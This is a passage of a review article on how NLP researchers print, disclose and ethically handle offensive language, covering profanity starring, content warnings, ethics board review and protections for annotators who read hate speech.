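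Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for papers from 2024 to 2026, so it is unclear whether practice has changed. Some papers do follow Nozza and Hovy's advice. For example, *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025), a study of how a chatbot paraphrases offensive text, puts a warning directly after the abstract, almost exactly where they recommend. A new count should be easier than the first because a language model can search whole proceedings for the euphemisms and placeholders that a search for symbols misses, though it still could not find words that authors left out.

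### PrOf and the legibility of starred words

Nozza and Hovy built PrOf, short for "profanity obfuscation", to make starring consistent. It is a table of offensive words and a program that uses it. They began with the English profanity from their survey, which gave 50 entries but only 37 different terms, because a word like "fuck" can be a noun, a verb or an adverb.

For French, German, Italian and Spanish, Nozza and Hovy looked up each English entry in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary organized by concept, and collected the related words. Many were useless, such as the Italian *avvitare*, which mainly means to fasten with a screw, and *pezzo di coda*, a word-for-word translation of "piece of tail" that means nothing rude in Italian. They filtered the candidates with an existing lexicon of hurtful words. Native speakers among their colleagues then removed anything that was not clearly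 profane and added an average of four missing terms. The finished table has 203 entries, ranging from 19 in German to 50 in English.

An author can run the program on a sentence or on the source file of a whole paper. It replaces the first vowel of each listed word with an asterisk, so "fuck" becomes "f*ck". In a compound it stars the first vowel of the offensive part, as in "femin*zis". A reader who does not recognize a starred word can look it up in the table, which gives the full spelling, the language, the part of speech and usually a link to a definition in BabelNet. The program can also restore the original words.

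Under the WOAH policy, the b-word becomes "b***h", which also fits "beach", "bench", "birth", "booth", "brush" and "bunch". PrOf produces "b*tch", which fits only "batch", "botch" and "butch" besides the intended word. In an angry sentence, the context makes either version clear, but the difference matters considerably in a keyword list, where readers have no context. In a paper on queer slang, even PrOf's version could leave a reader unsure whether the word is "butch".

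PrOf's rule is better for readers who need to identify the word, while the workshop's rule hides more from readers who would prefer not to see it. It is uncertain how much either rule hides in practice. Nozza and Hovy accept that a starred word still conveys a negative emotion, citing a 2015 dissertation on readers' responses to grawlixes, the strings of symbols that stand for swearing in comics. They see this as an advantage because the reader still senses the hostility of the message, but it also means that asterisks cannot fully protect readers.

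The dictionary link helps readers who don't know the starred word and so need a definition more than an extra letter. Nozza and Hovy give the example of a starred anti-Black slur that is almost impossible to guess without knowing the history of racism in America. The link only helps if the reader knows that PrOf exists and the table includes the word. The table contains no Danish, so it doesn't cover the starred Danish insult that Nozza and Hovy also use as an example. They hoped that other researchers would submit new words.

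It is hard to tell how many authors have adopted PrOf. Although Nozza helped organize WOAH in 2025, the call Calabrese (2025) circulated that year, *9th Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms (WOAH) @ACL*, directs authors only to the workshop's own policies.

### HarmCheck and its placeholders

HarmCheck, a checklist by Kirk and colleagues for researchers who set out to study harmful text, covers much more than spelling. Researchers complete it as a short written statement, either on its own or attached to other documentation of their data. Kirk and colleagues hope it will start a conversation about risk rather than be treated as a compliance form.

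Authors first describe who the research could harm, including researchers and annotators, and how they protected these people. They then describe their content warnings. At least one warning should appear a full page before the first harmful example, and separate warnings for particular sections, tables or figures should describe the kind of harm. In a four-page short paper, the one-page rule puts the first example of what the authors are studying at least a quarter of the way through.

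The next part, distance, covers how the layout separates harmful quotations from the authors' own words. Besides watermarks, Kirk and colleagues suggest gray type, which they compare to blurring disturbing images. An optional part, mainly for misinformation, covers corrections and sources. For example, a paper that quotes a false claim linking the MMR vaccine to autism should state next to it that no such link exists and give a reference. Finally, under "respect," authors report how they kept slurs to a minimum and removed personal information.

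The advice on sources is hard to apply to invented posts. Kirk and colleagues suggest a label such as "From a Twitter user, November 2020" where privacy allows. An invented post has no platform or date, so such a label would mislead readers. To follow both sets of guidelines, an author can say that the post is invented and describe where the original came from.

The placeholders that Kirk and colleagues recommend, as in "that [IDENTITY] is a [SLUR]", protect readers more than asterisks do, because they name no group and leave no word to decode. But they also hide which slur was used, which may be what readers of the research most need to know. Suppose a team reports that chatbots softened "[SLUR]" in six out of ten transcriptions of the landlord's letter. Readers could not tell whether the slur was the n-word or an obscure insult for the Irish, and the two results would mean very different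 things.

HarmCheck includes a question about whether authors have minimized slurs, but none about whether readers can still identify the words being studied. The WOAH organizers and Nozza and Hovy insist that readers be able to identify them. Authors can easily meet both requirements by using "[SLUR]" in the example sentences and writing "the n-word" once in the description of the method. Placeholders in the test itself or in released data raise separate problems because they change the model's input.

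These guidelines come from a small, overlapping group. Bertie Vidgen, one of HarmCheck's four authors, was an organizer of WOAH in 2020 and 2022, and Nozza joined the organizers later. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus in the field than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Kirk and colleagues also say they based their recommendations on typical workflows they knew of, without surveying how people handle text, and that all four of them are well-resourced researchers at Western institutions.

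### Whether content warnings help readers

All of these guidelines call for content warnings, but psychologists have found little evidence that warnings reduce distress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of the available experiments. Twelve reports met its criteria, according to Life in Mind's summary of the preprint.

People who saw a warning reacted to the negative material much as people who saw none did, but they felt worse while waiting for it. Warnings had no effect on educational outcomes. They either made no difference to whether people looked at the material or, in some circumstances, made people more likely to look.

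A later study tested avoidance outside the laboratory by having 261 people aged 17 to 25 keep a seven-day diary of the warnings they came across and whether they then viewed the content. Nearly 90 percent of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, usually out of curiosity, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). The Independent reports that the result held whether or not people suffered from trauma. In PsyPost's *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, Bridgland calls laboratory studies "inherently coercive" and notes that nobody has to view negative content in daily life. The diary study avoids this problem, though it depends on people reporting their own behavior accurately.

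It is less clear how far these findings apply to research papers. The meta-analysis included only warnings that material might trigger memories or emotions tied to past experiences. National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings* explains that the analysis excluded general notices such as PG-13 film ratings. A notice that a paper contains offensive language seems closer to a film rating. WOAH's sample warning is somewhere in between, because it mentions distress but not past experiences. None of this research appears to have tested notices in academic papers, whose readers usually have a professional reason to continue. A reviewer, for instance, would struggle to judge a paper without reading its examples.

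In 2022, Kirk and colleagues cited an earlier experiment by Bridgland and a colleague for the concern that warnings can reinforce harm, but judged that the benefits of clear signposting probably outweigh it. The meta-analysis partly supports them, since it found that warnings increased unease beforehand but did not worsen reactions to the material itself. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* also reports that six experiments with college students found warnings neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful, though these experiments may overlap with the studies in the meta-analysis.

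The better argument for a warning in a paper is that it gives readers a choice. Even if most readers look at the examples anyway, the rest can avoid them, provided they know where the examples are. If a notice under the abstract mentions only that the paper contains offensive language, these readers have to read everything or give up on the paper. A notice that the slurs are all in one table lets them skip the table and still study the method. HarmCheck's warnings for individual sections and tables are therefore more useful than the general notice that Nozza and Hovy recommend, and they take up only one more line.

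## Ethics boards and conference ethics review

Unlike asterisks and content warnings, which protect readers of a finished paper, ethics boards protect people who take part in a study, and they review it before it begins. The main conferences in natural language processing now run ethics reviews as well, after the paper is written. These reviews restrict slurs in research less than one might expect, because boards have authority over only some of this work and the conferences' rules explicitly allow offensive content.

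### Who counts as a human subject

US ethics boards get much of their authority from the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human subjects. The online federal code still included it in June 2026 (eCFR, *Title 45*). The rule covers such research when a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates it (HHS, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018), so an AI company that pays for its own tests may fall outside it.

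A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, such as a survey, or obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. Under this definition, annotators, people whose posts are scraped and a chatbot under test each have a different status.

Annotators interact with the research team, but they are human subjects only if the team also obtains information about them. *IYKYK* studied its annotators' own judgments of reclaimed slurs. If a team instead tested ten chatbots on the landlord's letter and hired two people to check whether each transcription contained the n-word, the answers would be information about the chatbots, so a board could reasonably treat the checkers as staff. The checkers would still read the slur as often as human subjects would, but the definition depends on what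 the team learns about people, not on what they read.

People whose posts are scraped usually have no contact with the research team, so whether they count as human subjects depends on whether the posts are private. Under the regulation, information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them. It is also private if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. A public post on X usually meets neither test, though a post in a closed support group might. A team that downloads public abuse may therefore have no human subjects among the people who wrote it, even if it could identify them all.

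A chatbot is not a living individual, so sending it the landlord's letter involves no human subject, however many slurs the prompt contains. A test that gets a chatbot to reveal private details about identifiable living people would be an exception, because the definition of a human subject covers people about whom researchers generate such information. The landlord has presumably died, and the regulation probably doesn't cover the historian's work anyway, because it excludes historical scholarship that focuses on specific individuals. A team that wants to type the n-word into a prompt, rather than a milder word, therefore normally needs no board's permission under the federal rules.

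### Minimal risk and exemption

When a study does have human subjects, the board considers how risky it is. The regulation calls a risk minimal if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This standard is hard to apply to offensive language. Someone who reads three abusive posts for a study may well have seen worse on social media, but few people read abuse for twenty hours a week, as an annotator might. The definition also leaves open whose daily life counts. A Black annotator may encounter the n-word as abuse more often than a white annotator does, but it would be perverse for a board to conclude that the study is therefore safer for the Black annotator.

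Some minimal-risk research is exempt from part of the regulation. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* reproduces an exemption for surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior. The exemption applies only under certain conditions, such as when researchers record the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone. Rating posts anonymously for offensiveness is much like answering a survey, so many annotation studies could qualify.

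Another exemption covers secondary research, which reuses existing information. According to the copy from MRDC, the US Army's medical research command, this exemption includes research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. Even a board that regards scraped posts as private could therefore exempt a study of them.

The word "exempt" is misleading, because somebody usually still has to check that the exemption applies. San Diego State University's guide *Exempt Review Categories* warns that exempt studies are not free of all board review. If a paper reports an exemption, someone outside the team has probably looked at the plan, but readers cannot tell whether anyone has if the paper doesn't mention ethics review at all.

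Other countries have their own rules, but their definitions can be very similar. For example, *What Is a Human Subject*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, uses almost the same words as the US regulation. Practice seems to vary more than wording, since researchers in some countries have no board to consult.

### How often papers report board review

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, measured how often NLP researchers seek ethics approval. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for phrases such as "review board", "ethics committee", "consent form" and "IRB". The search found 210 papers up to 2019, which they checked by hand. They concluded that researchers had sought approval for less than 0.8 percent of papers published since 2006, and for just under 1.3 percent of those published since 2016.

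Santy and colleagues count 94 percent of the 210 papers as having obtained approval. But they also report that 29 of the papers mentioned only a consent form and did not make clear whether a board was involved. That leaves at most 86 percent with clear evidence of approval, so the true rate may be slightly lower than they suggest. Their count could also be too low if some researchers obtained approval without mentioning it. Santy and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, though they rely on their own experience and on conversations with other researchers.

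A low rate of ethics board approval across the whole field is not very surprising, because a paper on faster machine translation may have nothing for a board to review. The rates for more relevant topics are more informative. At the 2020 ACL conference, only 1 of 42 papers on resources and evaluation and 3 of 24 on computational social science had approval. Some of the others presumably had no human subjects, but some probably did.

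Santy and colleagues also examined what the approvals covered in 58 non-workshop papers. Researchers had sought approval for data collection in 24 papers, annotation in 20, user studies in 12 and web scraping in seven, with some papers in more than one category. Only one paper had approval for reusing an existing dataset, and one for a whole system. Almost half of the papers that mentioned review dealt with sensitive subjects such as hate speech, mental health or medicine. Boards therefore mostly reviewed the stages at which people supply or label text, and rarely the testing of finished systems.

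The rates also varied by country. At the main conferences from 2012 to 2020, 47 of 5,368 US papers (0.88 percent) mentioned board review or a consent form, compared with 2 of 2,350 Chinese papers (0.09 percent). The gap is too large to be chance, but it could reflect different topics or different terms for ethics review as well as different practice.

Researchers who build hate speech datasets seem to report review more often. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 such datasets in 36 languages. Fourteen of the papers that introduced them reported approval or exemption, and another 27 discussed ethical matters, such as anonymization, without stating whether anyone had reviewed the study. The survey gives no total for papers, but there were probably somewhat fewer than 135, since some introduced more than one dataset. The share reporting approval or exemption would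 then be a little over 10 percent.

This is more than ten times the rate that Santy and colleagues found for the whole field. The comparison is rough, since every paper in the newer survey presents a dataset and most NLP papers do not. Wang and colleagues also caution that a paper without an ethics discussion may still have gone through review, but readers of about nine in ten of these papers cannot tell whether a board considered the people who had to read the hate speech.

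### Ethics review at NAACL 2021

Conferences can examine papers that no ethics board has seen. NAACL, the North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), introduced its own ethics review in 2021, with a committee of 36 people. Technical reviewers and the area chairs who supervised them flagged about 150 papers for ethics review.

*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, a set of slides by the conference's program chairs (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), describes the outcome. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 13 papers on certain conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds, together only about one in nine of the flagged papers. The program chairs, who made the final decisions, conditionally accepted seven papers, six of which appeared. Some of the papers that had worried the ethics chairs were rejected on technical grounds anyway.

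Most of the problems were insufficient thought about the research's implications, possible violations of copyright or terms of service, or the treatment of participants, such as their pay. The slides do not mention offensive language, but they don't list the papers' topics either, so the 150 may have included some hate speech papers. The sample letter that the program chairs reproduce requires authors to explain who could be harmed if their technology fails and whether it works equally well for different groups. Authors can meet conditions like these by adding a few paragraphs, without changing any examples.

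The two groups of chairs disagreed about whether this review duplicates the work of ethics boards. The ethics chairs argued that a board decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while a conference decides whether to publish it. The program chairs replied that these are essentially the same question. They pointed out that boards have training and time, whereas a conference has a few weeks to review many studies. The ethics committee had sometimes objected to research even though the authors reported approval from their own boards. The program chairs thought this happened partly because authors could explain themselves to a board but not to the committee.

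The program chairs have a good case on pay and consent, because a board can correct these problems before anyone takes part. They are less convincing on offensive language. A board that approves an annotation study has considered the annotators, but people who later read the paper are not human subjects, so the board has no particular reason to consider how the authors print slurs. A team that only tests chatbots may never deal with a board. Conference review adds something in both cases, because the conference is the first outside body to look at the offensive words.

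The program chairs acknowledged that some authors, including those without an institution, have no ethics board. They suggested that the ACL could run a permanent board for these authors, which would take considerable resources but perhaps fewer than having volunteers review every flagged paper.

### What authors now have to disclose

Many NLP authors now submit through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by several conferences. As part of the submission, they fill in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which has three items that directly concern offensive language.

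In item B4, authors state whether they have discussed how they checked their data for offensive content and for information that identifies people. According to the instructions, offensive content is "not necessarily bad", because swear words occur naturally in text and hate speech may be the subject of the research. Item D1 concerns the full instructions that participants received, including any warnings about risk. The example given is a crowdsourcing task that might show people offensive content, which the team should ideally warn them about. In item D4, authors state whether an ethics board approved the data collection or found it exempt. According to the instructions, whether such review is required depends on the country.

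Authors may answer "no" to any of these items if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. But the organizers will reject a submission without review if it systematically lacks both the relevant sections and the reasons. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), that conference and later ones publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. A future version of the survey by Santy and colleagues could therefore use the answers to D4 instead of searching for phrases.

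The checklist requires authors to consider whether their data contain offensive content, but no item covers whether they left any out. A team that tested chatbots only on mild insults could answer every question truthfully without mentioning that it had avoided the n-word. The general item on limitations, where authors reflect on the scope of their claims, would be a natural place to admit this, but they would have to think of it themselves.

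### Which papers get an in-depth review

Reviewers and editors can also flag a paper for a full ethics review. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) try to reduce unnecessary flags, which they say burden the process and could hinder valuable research. They advise that neither the use of human annotators nor a sensitive topic is enough by itself to justify a flag, but that a full review may be justified if annotators have to read potentially traumatizing material, such as hate speech. The purpose of the review is then to assess whether the team took adequate precautions.

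These guidelines are consistent with the checklist, since a project can be acceptable and still deserve a closer look. But they treat research on hate speech differently from most other research. A team that asks annotators to label racist abuse has to plan for a possible ethics review, while one working with film reviews can expect none.

ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, a guide for conference organizers, reports that about 4 percent of submissions have received a full ethics review and recommends 5 percent. However, its formula for recruiting reviewers provides enough people for only 2 to 3 percent. The guide gives no separate figure for papers on offensive language, which probably get a full review more often.

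The guide also limits what ethics reviewers may demand. They should explain each problem in terms of the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could fix it. In one of the guide's examples of a bad review, the only objection is that a paper has no documented IRB approval. The guide notes that "IRB" is a US term and that IRB approval is not a universal requirement, though a reviewer may ask whether the authors worked with an ethics board.

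Ordinary reviewers have more freedom, because the guide states that the existence of an ethics committee should not discourage them from rejecting papers over ethical concerns. A reviewer who dislikes the quoted slurs can mark a paper down without flagging it, so an ethics specialist might never assess the objection. This resembles the invented review that Kirk and colleagues used to illustrate researchers' fears, and is probably a more realistic threat to an author than a formal ethics rejection.

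### Three recent annotation studies

*Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects whom a message supports or attacks. Four temporary workers spent about 20 hours a week for eight weeks labeling 1,838 texts, some of them from pro-ISIS accounts, misogynist forums and the social network Gab. Because the texts could be toxic and might affect the workers' mental health, the team obtained separate approvals from an IRB and an HRPO, an office that oversees human research for the US Defense Department.

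*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) also cited possible mental health risks, but the researchers' board classed the study as exempt. The study recruited 828 people to judge whether posts were toxic to groups such as Muslims, women and Black people, and each person spent roughly 25 to 28 minutes on the task. The different outcomes make sense, since half an hour of unpleasant reading is much closer to daily life than 160 hours of it.

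The third study is an exception. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria that could include misogyny, transphobia and references to gender-based violence. The study had no formal institutional ethics review, even though nine annotators each labeled 3,200 comments, which must have taken far longer than half an hour. The team adopted its own precautions, including a content warning and breaks, and did not treat a comment's public visibility as its author's consent.

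Koch and colleagues don't explain the lack of review. Several of them work at universities in the United States and Europe, so lack of access to a board was probably not the reason. Their precautions may have been as good as those a board would have required, but nobody independent of the project had to approve them, which left the annotators with less protection if the team misjudged the risk. Whether a study gets formal review thus appears to depend on institutions and funders as well as on how much abuse people have to read.

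### Whether boards block research on offensive language

Ethics boards allow some of this research. Friedman and colleagues received both of their approvals. The boards for *ModelCitizens* and the *IYKYK* study classed both studies as exempt, even though the *IYKYK* annotators had to judge posts containing the n-word. None of these papers reports that a board made the team remove a word.

However, published papers are unlikely to record refusals, because a team whose study is turned down has no results to publish and little reason to publicize the decision. The two approvals and two exemptions show that boards do not always block such work, but they are not evidence of how often boards do.

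The evidence of delay is better. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues estimate that a team may need weeks, and sometimes months, to develop a plan, revise it and get it approved. US researchers with federal support cannot start a study that requires approval until they have it. A two-month wait is a serious problem for a team testing a new chatbot, because the company may have replaced the model by then. But the estimate applies to human-subjects research in general. Showing that offensive language causes additional delay would require a comparison with studies of harmless text.

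There is less evidence that ethics review changed how studies were designed. The conditions at NAACL changed papers after the research was over, and the program chairs wrote that some projects would have needed rethinking at the start. They do not connect any of these cases to offensive words. The annotation teams describe consent forms, warnings and support without specifying whether a board required these measures or the teams chose them.

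When researchers change a study because they expect an ethics board to object, they leave little record of the change. Suppose a team plans to ask annotators about the n-word but replaces it with "idiot" before applying, and the board approves the study within a week. The board's files would show no refusal, delay or request for changes. The interviews by Kempner and colleagues make such changes plausible but don't show how common they are in this field.

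Some of the missing evidence should be easy to collect. The ACL's guide already asks conference organizers to record how many papers reviewers flag, how many get a full review, and how many the conference accepts conditionally or rejects on ethical grounds. If organizers published these numbers separately for papers on offensive language, readers could see whether such papers fare worse. To study ethics boards, a researcher could compare the first draft of each application with the approved version. Neither record would include words that a team dropped before writing anything down, so someone would also have to ask researchers, preferably including those who abandoned a study.

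## Limits on what annotators are asked to read

Even with an ethics board's approval, a research team has to decide how much abuse its annotators will read, in what form and for how long. Teams set these limits mainly to prevent psychological harm, but the limits can also change a study's results because they affect how many labels it can collect and whose judgments those labels record.

### How reading abuse affects people

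The paper most directly concerned with the distress of hate speech annotators, Al Emadi and Zaghouani's *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies* (2024), is a literature review with no data of its own. They conclude that prolonged exposure to hate speech harms the mental and physical health of annotators and researchers. They intended to survey both groups but ran out of time to get ethics board approval. Much of the literature they cite is about other groups, such as trauma therapists and content moderators, who decide what platforms remove. They argue that annotators have a harder job than moderators because annotators must study each item closely enough to choose a label. That may be true of a single item, but many annotators work on a project for weeks, while a moderator may do the job for years.

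For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers asked people who were labeling toxic text how the work affected their well-being, compared with similar work on harmless text. About 30 percent said the effect was much more negative, 32 percent said it was slightly more negative, 26 percent noticed no difference, and 11 percent found the toxic text less of a burden. The unrounded percentages imply at least 53 annotators. Most of them answered several times, and the researchers counted each person's most negative answer. This is a fair way to measure how many people the work ever bothered, but it overstates how negatively it usually affected them.

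A later project, on the chatbot Sparrow, found far less distress. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3 percent), annotators described a more negative effect than similar tasks had. In another task, 13 of 209 raters (6.2 percent) did. The 2.3 percent is a share of surveys, so someone who felt bad in one survey out of ten would barely affect it, whereas the earlier study would have counted that person as affected. The Sparrow team suggests that letting annotators skip tasks and mixing rules about harm with other rules helped, but did not test this. The text the annotators read may also have been milder.

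These surveys measured discomfort rather than illness. Clinical evidence comes mainly from moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On standard questionnaires, 25.9 percent scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5 percent for probable depression.

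Gauthier and colleagues also compared 19 US moderators with 26 data labelers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing material. A questionnaire indicated probable PTSD in five moderators, but trained interviewers diagnosed current PTSD in only one. They found a current mood disorder in three moderators and nobody in the comparison group, so the paper's finding that moderators were about eight times as likely to have such a disorder rests on three people. The interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly worse than the comparison group's, though the moderators' average was only about 5 on an 80-point scale. The researchers did not assess anybody before they took the job, so they cannot rule out that the moderators already differed.

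These results are hard to apply to text because the international moderators also handled images and video, and nobody can separate the effects. About two-thirds of the moderators had reviewed child abuse material, and most had reviewed terrorist content. One of the main symptoms, vivid and unwanted memories of the material, seems more likely after a video than after a sentence. But a sentence can revive an annotator's own memories. In *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), one person who designs labeling tasks said that a worker had blamed the task for giving him PTSD. For text, there is good evidence of discomfort but only weak evidence of lasting illness, and these studies don't separate the effect of slurs from that of threats or other abuse.

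Even less is known about red-teamers, who try to make AI systems misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that there is little empirical research on how the work affects them. It notes that they have to imagine worst cases and think like an attacker, as well as read the systems' responses. *AURA* (2024) surveys and interviews red-teamers, moderators and data labelers about well-being. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends that red-teamers deliberately step out of their role after each session, an idea it adapts from other professions. This advice is more relevant to red-teamers who write racist abuse for hours than to those who test chatbots on the landlord's letter.

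### Briefing, consent and the right to stop

Kirk and colleagues recommend that teams brief people on the risks, check in with them regularly, limit their exposure and provide psychological support. They want annotators to have both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback, and time to talk about the work, even if only to vent. Friedman and colleagues did something similar in their eight-week study. Their annotators signed consent forms and discussed difficult cases with the researchers in group sessions, although the sessions were mainly meant to refine the definitions.

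Many papers report little protection for annotators. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four people label song segments that included violence, misogyny and drug references. The only protection the paper describes is informing the annotators about the material. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only two works that mentioned emotional support for annotators. Some teams may have provided support without reporting it.

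Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small jobs for pay. Seventeen had worked with hate speech. Some warned workers explicitly, while one only listed keywords such as "toxicity" and "minority groups". Another assumed that regular internet use had already hardened workers to such material.

The right to stop can also be weaker than it sounds. One designer told workers that they could leave at any time without harm to their standing, but those who left early lost their pay. A worker who needs the money may carry on despite being upset. Another designer noticed that the platform's feedback form appeared only at the end of the task, so anyone who quit in distress never saw it. A third made a feedback form pop up when somebody tried to leave. Without such a form, a team will hear little from workers who quit in distress, and may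 conclude that the task upset nobody.

Support after the task is usually a list of contacts. For example, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a disclaimer that tells annotators where to find help online, and one designer whom Qian and colleagues interviewed offered a helpline. These accounts do not show whether anyone used the help or felt better afterward.

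### What a daily cap costs

*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends capping annotation at three hours a day, with regular breaks and meetings, and claims that simple precautions like these are enough to safeguard annotators' mental health. The advice is sensible, but there is too little evidence to support that claim.

Some teams set stricter limits than others. In *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) gave each annotator no more than 50 memes a day. Limits were looser in *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of messages that stir up fear of Muslims, where batches grew from 100 posts to 500 as annotators gained experience. The researchers advised annotators to take breaks and not to finish a batch in one sitting.

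A low daily cap makes annotation take much longer. A team that wants three labels for each of 10,000 texts needs 30,000 judgments. Four annotators would need 150 working days, or about seven months, if each labeled 50 texts a day, and about 19 working days if each labeled 400.

| Annotators | Texts per person per day | Working days | Texts per person in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 7,500 |
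| 4 | 400 | 19 | 7,500 |
| 32 | 50 | 19 | about 940 |

An annotator who spends 27 seconds on each text can read 400 a day without breaking the three-hour rule. At that speed, an annotator with a cap of 50 texts would finish in less than 25 minutes. The two daily limits therefore offer very different levels of protection.

A daily cap also spreads out each annotator's exposure without reducing the total. Each of the four annotators reads 7,500 texts under either cap, and only hiring more people reduces that number. But then 32 people read abuse instead of four, and the team has to train them all. Hiring is harder when annotators must belong to a particular community. *IYKYK* ended up with only 21 annotators for three communities.

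Swain and colleagues' project gives an idea of how long annotation takes under a daily cap. Twelve annotators shared 6,300 memes that each needed three labels, so each person had 1,575 to label. At 50 a day, that takes at least 32 working days. The 4,854 memes they judged toxic then went through a second round, which required about 25 more days. Every meme in the second round was toxic, compared with 77 percent in the first, so the same cap allowed more toxic material per day. A cap based on severity would avoid this, but the team would need to know how bad each item was before anyone had labeled it.

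There is little evidence for any particular limit. Gauthier and colleagues found that the hours moderators spent on distressing material each day did not reliably predict their symptoms. But most of the moderators spent about four hours a day or less on such material, probably because employers already limited it, so the finding doesn't show that caps are useless. Other studies that the paper cites link more exposure to more distress. Moderators who rated their workplace's support for well-being as poor were more depressed, which suggests that a good supervisor may matter as much as a low quota, though depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly.

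### Blurred images and masked words

Teams can also change what annotators see. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested six designs with workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Designs with interactive blurring, which let workers control what they uncovered, could reduce the emotional impact without making moderation slower or less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that annotators can be protected without making their labels worse, but the study used violent and adult images, not text.

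Kirk and colleagues suggest that teams could consider masking harmful words in text, but warn that this might constrain the annotation. Masking often removes the word that the annotator has to judge, whereas a blurred photograph may still show that two people are fighting. An annotator who reads "proud to be a [SLUR]" has to guess whether the word is "queer", which would suggest pride, or a slur that the group has never reclaimed. If the annotator guesses wrong, the dataset will contain a label that looks certain but was based on a different sentence.

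Another approach is to hide the target of the abuse and leave the rest of the text visible. For one group of moderators, *HateBuffer* (Park et al., 2025) hid words that could identify the target and underlined the offensive expressions. A control group saw the targets marked but not hidden. The researchers then asked the first group whether they would have made the same decisions with the targets visible. This question matters for research labels too, because "They should all go home" could be about football fans or refugees, and only the remark about refugees is likely to count as hate speech.

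Masking causes fewer problems when a team only wants to know whether a chatbot avoided a word. Once a program has picked out the transcriptions of the landlord's letter that contain the n-word, people need to check only the rest, most of which don't contain the slur. The annotators could compare these with a copy of the letter that has a placeholder where the slur was, because they only need to identify what replaced the word, not judge how offensive it was.

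### How protection can change the labels

Asking annotators for consent and letting them stop changes who provides the labels. Kirk and colleagues summarize a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that annotators who scored high on measures of racist and conservative beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. They also cite a 2019 study in which men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. If the people most disturbed by a text are also the most likely to leave, the remaining annotators will probably rate it as milder.

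A few departures could change a result. Suppose that six of ten annotators consider a post hateful and four do not. If three of the six leave because the work upsets them, most of the remaining annotators do not consider it hateful. This is plausible, but neither study measured who drops out of annotation projects. The effect could also be the opposite if members of a targeted group stay because they care about the research.

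One designer interviewed by Qian and colleagues avoided screening tools so as not to exclude marginalized people. Another turned off a filter for workers who had agreed to sensitive tasks, because the study needed people who would react to the material. These choices may produce more representative labels, but they also expose people who had not volunteered for this kind of work.

Warnings may affect how the annotators who stay label content. Several designers worried that a detailed warning would make workers look for harm, so one preferred vague wording about "potentially" sensitive topics. An experiment with a much stronger intervention suggests that what people think about beforehand can affect their labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some first talked briefly with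 a chatbot about their own experience of these subjects. They gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale and called 17.3 percent of posts clearly harmful, compared with 2.78 and 9.5 percent for the others.

Recruiting people for their relevant experience did not by itself make a significant difference to the harm ratings. Losing some of these people as dropouts might therefore matter less than how the team prepares those who stay. But the posts contained no slurs, and the researchers had chosen them to divide opinion. The conversation was also emotionally difficult, because several participants described discrimination or religious hostility. If recalling painful experiences helps people recognize harm, a team may have to choose between getting better labels and sparing its annotators distress.

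Teams can also reduce exposure by collecting fewer labels per text. With one label per text instead of three, the four annotators with a cap of 50 texts a day would finish in 50 working days instead of 150, and each would read 2,500 texts. Kaur and colleagues collected a single label for 2,238 of their 2,396 song segments (93 percent). All four annotators labeled the other 158, and their agreement on toxicity was substantial but far from perfect. Other annotators would probably have disputed some of the single labels, but readers cannot tell which.

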